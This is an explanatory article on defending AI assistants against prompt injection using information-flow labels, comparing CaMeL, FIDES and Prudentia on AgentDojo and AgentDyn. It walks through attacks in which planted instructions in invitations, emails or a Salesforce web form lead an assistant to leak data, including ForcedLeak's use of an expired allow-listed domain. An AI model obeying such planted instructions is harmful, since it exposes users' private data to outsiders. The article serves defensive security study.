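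The order of the entries doesn't affect the final label. The model follows the instructions in the invitation and proposes a call that creates a new event with a summary of the day in its description. The proposed call inherits the context window's label, so it is untrusted and readable only by Alice.

1. The runtime applies the trusted-action rule. Creating an event has consequences, and the decision to create this one came from a window containing untrusted text. The rule forbids the call.
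2. It applies the permitted-flow rule. Alice's colleagues could read the new event, but the label on the summary lists only Alice. This rule forbids the call too.
3. The runtime refuses the write, so the calendar service never receives it. Alice still gets her answer, because she may read everything behind it.

Each rule can prevent a leak when a labeling mistake defeats the other. If the company had labeled all mail and invitations from colleagues as trusted, the first rule would have allowed the event, but the second would still have kept the private appointment out of it. If the appointment's label had wrongly listed her colleagues as readers, only the first rule would have stopped the leak.

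But the same labels also block actions that Alice wants. If she replies "then book that hour for me", the runtime has to refuse because the invitation is still in the context window. An assistant that can't act after reading one invitation would be of little use. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, try to solve this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

### CaMeL: a plan that the email can't change

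Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on a two-model pattern that Willison had proposed two years earlier, in which one model plans the work and is never given untrusted text, while the other processes untrusted text but can't call tools.

Suppose Alice asks for a summary of the airline's latest email and wants it sent to Bob.

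1. The planning model sees only her request. It writes a short program that finds the email, has it summarized and sends the summary to Bob.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text in a variable that the planning model can't read.
3. The second model receives the email and produces a summary, which the interpreter stores in another variable.
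4. The interpreter checks the labels on the summary and on Bob's address, then sends the message if the policy allows it.

If the email contains instructions to forward Alice's inbox, the second model may well be fooled by them. But it can only return text. The program has no step that forwards an inbox, and untrusted text can't add tool calls to it.

The email can still affect the data that passes through the plan. It could cause the second model to write a false summary. If Alice had asked the assistant to send the summary to "the address in the email", a stranger could also have chosen the recipient without changing any of the plan's steps. CaMeL therefore needs labels as well as a fixed plan. The labels show that the address came from untrusted text, so the interpreter can block private data from going there.

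CaMeL is less flexible because its plan can't depend on what the tools return, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out. Someone also has to write the policies that the interpreter enforces. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defenses against prompt injection, left CaMeL out of one set of tests because CaMeL required extensive policies for each group of tools.

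### FIDES: labels in the assistant's loop

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. The runtime labels each field that a tool returns. If a field's label is stricter than the context window's, the runtime stores the field in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the window keeps its trusted label. The model can still pass the variable to a tool or have a second model, which has no tools, answer a question about its contents.

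In the calendar case, the invitation's description would go into a variable. The planning model could use the times of Alice's meetings to work out whether she was free, without reading the sender's instructions. It could then book the hour, because nothing untrusted had entered its context window. The sender chose the invitation's start time, but a developer could reasonably accept it because a time can't contain instructions.

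FIDES extends this idea to other short answers. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to check her three latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar.

1. The runtime hides the emails in variables.
2. The planning model asks the second model whether they contain a meeting request, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. It reads the answer, which is "yes".
4. It asks the second model to extract the date, time and participants in a fixed format. The result goes into another variable.
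5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

A stranger could trick this assistant into adding a false meeting, but a yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction to the planning model to forward the inbox. FIDES records an answer's type in its label, so a policy can allow a yes or no from untrusted text while rejecting free-form text. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from eight options carries at most three, but the type labels don't add these amounts up. Two yes-or-no answers together still have the yes-or-no type, even though twenty of them can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

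Sometimes the planning model needs to read the full text stored in a variable. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES allows this, but the context window then becomes untrusted, and the runtime blocks later calls that require a trusted decision.

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can guarantee *explicit secrecy*. Suppose two versions of the stored data differ only in their secrets, and an outsider can't tell them apart. Under explicit secrecy, the outsider still can't tell them apart after the same operations, the ones the assistant carried out, are applied to both. The assistant therefore can't copy a secret into a public place.

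An assistant can still reveal a secret through its choice of actions. If it sends Bob the message "Alice is unavailable" only on days when she has a medical appointment, Bob may learn to recognize those days even though the message never mentions the appointment. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee that covers such patterns too restrictive because, in effect, an assistant that had read anything secret could no longer use any tool that might write something public.

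The guarantee also depends on correct labels and policies, and on trustworthy tools. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely.

### What the guarantees cost

Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues used for Progent. Its four simulated environments contain 97 ordinary tasks, such as summarizing unread email and forwarding the summary to a team leader. Each environment also has attack tasks, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo places the attacker's text inside realistic content, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated environment to see whether the assistant sent the email or moved the money, so no model has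 to judge the result.

The version of AgentDojo used in *SecOPD* (2026), a study of another defense, pairs ordinary tasks with attacks in 949 combinations, 560 of them in the office environment. AgentDojo measures how many tasks an assistant completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. These figures need not add up to 100%, because an assistant can do what both its user and the attacker want in the same run.

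In Costa and colleagues' tests, an assistant based on GPT-4o with no defense carried out 152 of the attacks. FIDES with its policy checks turned off still allowed 21, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and acting on its contents. With the checks on, no attack succeeded. AgentDojo's code counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that the policies had worked as intended.

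The checks also blocked legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last row weights each environment by its number of tasks.

| Environment | No checks | Checks, untrusted text in view | Checks, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
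| All 97 tasks | 82 | 41 | 52 |

Hiding untrusted text therefore recovered only some of the tasks lost to the checks, and it made results on the travel tasks worse. The policy allowed many travel tools to run after the model had read untrusted text, so hiding it had little benefit, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering. With o1, FIDES completed 16% more tasks on average than an assistant under the same checks that hid nothing. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle the variables better. FIDES also makes extra model calls, which add time and expense, and it had not been optimized for efficiency.

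Its security result also needs some qualification. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't know in advance where an attack will appear. It would have to either distrust everything an outsider can write, which would probably block more tasks, or risk missing a field. The experiments also left out the restricted answer types, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

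CaMeL's results were similar. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reducing attack success on AgentDojo to almost zero while remaining highly useful. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in completed tasks for systems of this kind at up to 30%.

### Fewer approvals and harder tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, whose team includes several of FIDES's designers, argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. Many products ask a person to approve every action with consequences. An unprotected assistant's score therefore assumes unlimited approvals, whereas FIDES earned its score without any. They propose measuring the share of tasks an assistant completes with at most k approvals per task:

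TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks).

TCR stands for task completion rate, and FIDES's 52% score is a TCR@0. The researchers also add up the approvals needed for all the tasks an assistant completes. Even simple labels cut this total by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

Prudentia adds two things to FIDES. It gives the planning model the labels and rules, so the model can avoid opening a variable too early. It also lets the model prompt the user to *endorse* a piece of text, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If Bob emails Alice a list of ten tasks, she can endorse the email once to let her assistant do them all, instead of approving each one separately. Without approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES on AgentDojo. It also reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

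These figures come from runs without attacks, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve every request. They did not test whether Alice would notice an eleventh item that a stranger had hidden in the email. If she missed it, one mistaken endorsement would do more harm than one mistaken approval, because the system would trust the hidden instruction for the rest of the task.

Li and colleagues also object that AgentDojo makes planning in advance look too easy. By their count, only six of its 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 tasks as depending on what the assistant reads. The counts probably differ because a plan made before the assistant reads anything can still prepare for some possibilities, such as a yes or a no. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defense can ignore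 every instruction it finds and lose almost nothing.

The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and all require planning along the way. Each also includes at least one outside instruction that the assistant has to follow, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. Defenses that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, became much less useful. According to *AutoDojo*, CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, with or without an attack, and no attacks succeeded. Progent also did much worse than on AgentDojo, because a model had trouble writing accurate policies for so many tools.

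Li and colleagues designed these tasks to require what CaMeL rules out, so its score of zero doesn't predict how it would handle ordinary office work. The score does show that an attack success rate means little on its own, because an assistant that does nothing can't leak anything.

### Why lists of permitted destinations fail

Most companies have not rebuilt their assistants around labels. After a leak, they usually block the route the data took. Willison lists more than a dozen assistants that had leak flaws and says their makers fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking the route. But he considers the possible routes "almost limitless". Any tool that can load an image, call a web service or show the user a link could carry data out.

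A list of permitted destinations blocks every address that isn't on it, which seems safer, but an attack can still get past it. In September 2025, Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack that bypassed the list Salesforce used for Agentforce, its product for building assistants that work with customer records.

1. An outsider filled in a Web-to-Lead form, which companies use to collect sales inquiries on their websites, and included instructions for an assistant.
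2. When Agentforce processed the inquiry, the model followed the instructions and gathered customer data, such as email addresses.
3. It put the data into the address of an image.
4. The image was on a domain that Salesforce's list permitted, so the browser could request it. But the domain had expired, and an attacker could take it over and read the data from the incoming request.

Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, explains that an expired domain keeps its trusted status even when an attacker controls it. Noma reported the flaw on July 28, and Salesforce introduced new controls on September 8, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce secured the expired domain again and now lets its assistants send output only to addresses on a trusted list. This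 fixes the flaw Noma found, but the new protection also relies on a list, so someone has to keep checking who owns each domain on it.

A list of permitted domains can fail even if every domain on it belongs to the right company. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, permitted Microsoft services passed the data on to the attacker's server. Many permitted services also have public areas. Willison describes a tool for GitHub, a code-sharing site, that could read public comments and private projects and propose changes that other people could see. An attacker could post a comment telling the assistant to copy private data into a proposed change, then read it there without the data leaving GitHub.

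These lists name servers, but Alice cares which people can read her data. The permitted-flow rule depends on who can read the data, so it would treat a private project and a public comment on GitHub differently. However, it needs an accurate list of readers for every destination, and a web server can't provide one. For web addresses, Meta suggests a simpler restriction, which is to let an assistant open only addresses it received from trusted sources and none it constructed itself. This stops an attacker from making it add Alice's data to the end of an address. The choice of address can still reveal something, but picking one of 1,000 fixed links conveys only about ten bits, far less than a meeting summary.

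An assistant's answer to its own user can also leak private data. FIDES normally treats such answers as harmless and checks only tool calls, which works if the answer appears as plain text. But if the browser loads images in the answer, as it did in EchoLeak, the image requests can carry private data to whoever runs the image server, so the runtime has to check the answer before displaying it.

### When the next step is in the email

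Suppose Alice asks her assistant to pay the electricity bill in a file. It's easy to fix the steps in advance, reading the file and then sending the money, but the account number comes from the file, which an outsider wrote. If the policy requires a trusted account number, the runtime blocks the payment. Many of FIDES's failures on banking tasks were like this, and Costa and colleagues consider them intended behavior. The labels correctly show that an outsider chose the account, but they can't show whether that outsider is the electricity company. To check, the runtime could ask Alice or use a per-call check that compares the number with accounts she has paid before.

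If an email determines which action to take as well as its details, the planning model can let the second model choose from a short menu. Costa and colleagues give the example of scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. An attacker may influence the choice, so the menu should contain only actions that would do little harm if chosen wrongly. Forwarding an email to an address that an outsider supplied would be a poor option.

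Some tasks, such as dealing with anything urgent in an inbox, can't be reduced to a menu of options. For these, Alice can endorse the emails one by one, approve each action, or accept an assistant without a guarantee.

### Labels that spread until nothing may leave

Labels become stricter as an assistant reads more, and they never loosen by themselves. Suppose Alice's assistant reads a launch schedule open to the whole company, a budget open to Alice and Carol, and a personnel file open only to Alice. Everything it writes afterward is restricted to Alice, even a sentence drawn entirely from the launch schedule. An unnecessary step can also make the integrity label stricter. In a Slack task, FIDES's planning model requested a list of channels even though the user had already named the right one. The list contained untrusted text, which lowered the trust level of the whole session.

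Hiding data in variables slows this down because the runtime can label each variable separately. Starting a new session also helps, provided the assistant doesn't carry over text from the old one. Another approach is to work out which documents influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe earlier research in which the system found a smaller set of inputs that led to a similar answer, then regenerated the answer from those alone. The new answer depends only on those inputs, so it can properly have a looser label.

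Labels can also be too permissive. They would allow the answer that reveals Bob's salary, because everyone in the channel is allowed to see each fact it draws on. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation as one of two main gaps remaining in authorization for assistants.

### Who may lift a label

Someone must be able to loosen the labels on an assistant's data, or the assistant would soon be unable to share anything with anyone. *Endorsement* means treating previously untrusted text as trusted, and *declassification* means allowing more readers to see secret data. Kolluri and colleagues included endorsement in Prudentia but deliberately left out general declassification, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on context. Prudentia instead asks the user about the particular message.

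Software could also lift labels automatically. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no prompt injection in it, though they warn against weakening the guarantee too much. Relying on a classifier would weaken it seriously, because Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks usually got past such classifiers, and a document that fooled the classifier would be trusted as much as Alice's own request.

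A system can also lift a label by assuming that the user meant to. In Kolluri and colleagues' experiments, a call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two rules, so if the decision to send came from trusted text, the data may go to people who aren't on its label. This is sensible when Alice says "send Bob my doctor's address". But if she asks the assistant to post a summary of her day in the team channel, the same policy lets it include her cardiologist appointment, which she may not have thought about when she chose the channel. Requiring both rules would block the post, and the runtime could then show her which entry caused the problem.

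Alice can reasonably decide whether colleagues may know about her own appointment, but the background check that Maya can read is about Julian, who disclosed the record only for pre-employment screening. Maya's permission to read the note doesn't give her the right to add readers. If the background check had its own label naming Maya and the compliance staff, the runtime could have stopped the email to Ethan, but asking Maya whether to send it anyway would not have been enough. The company would have to give the right to approve new readers to someone else, such as the compliance officer, and have the runtime send the request to that person.
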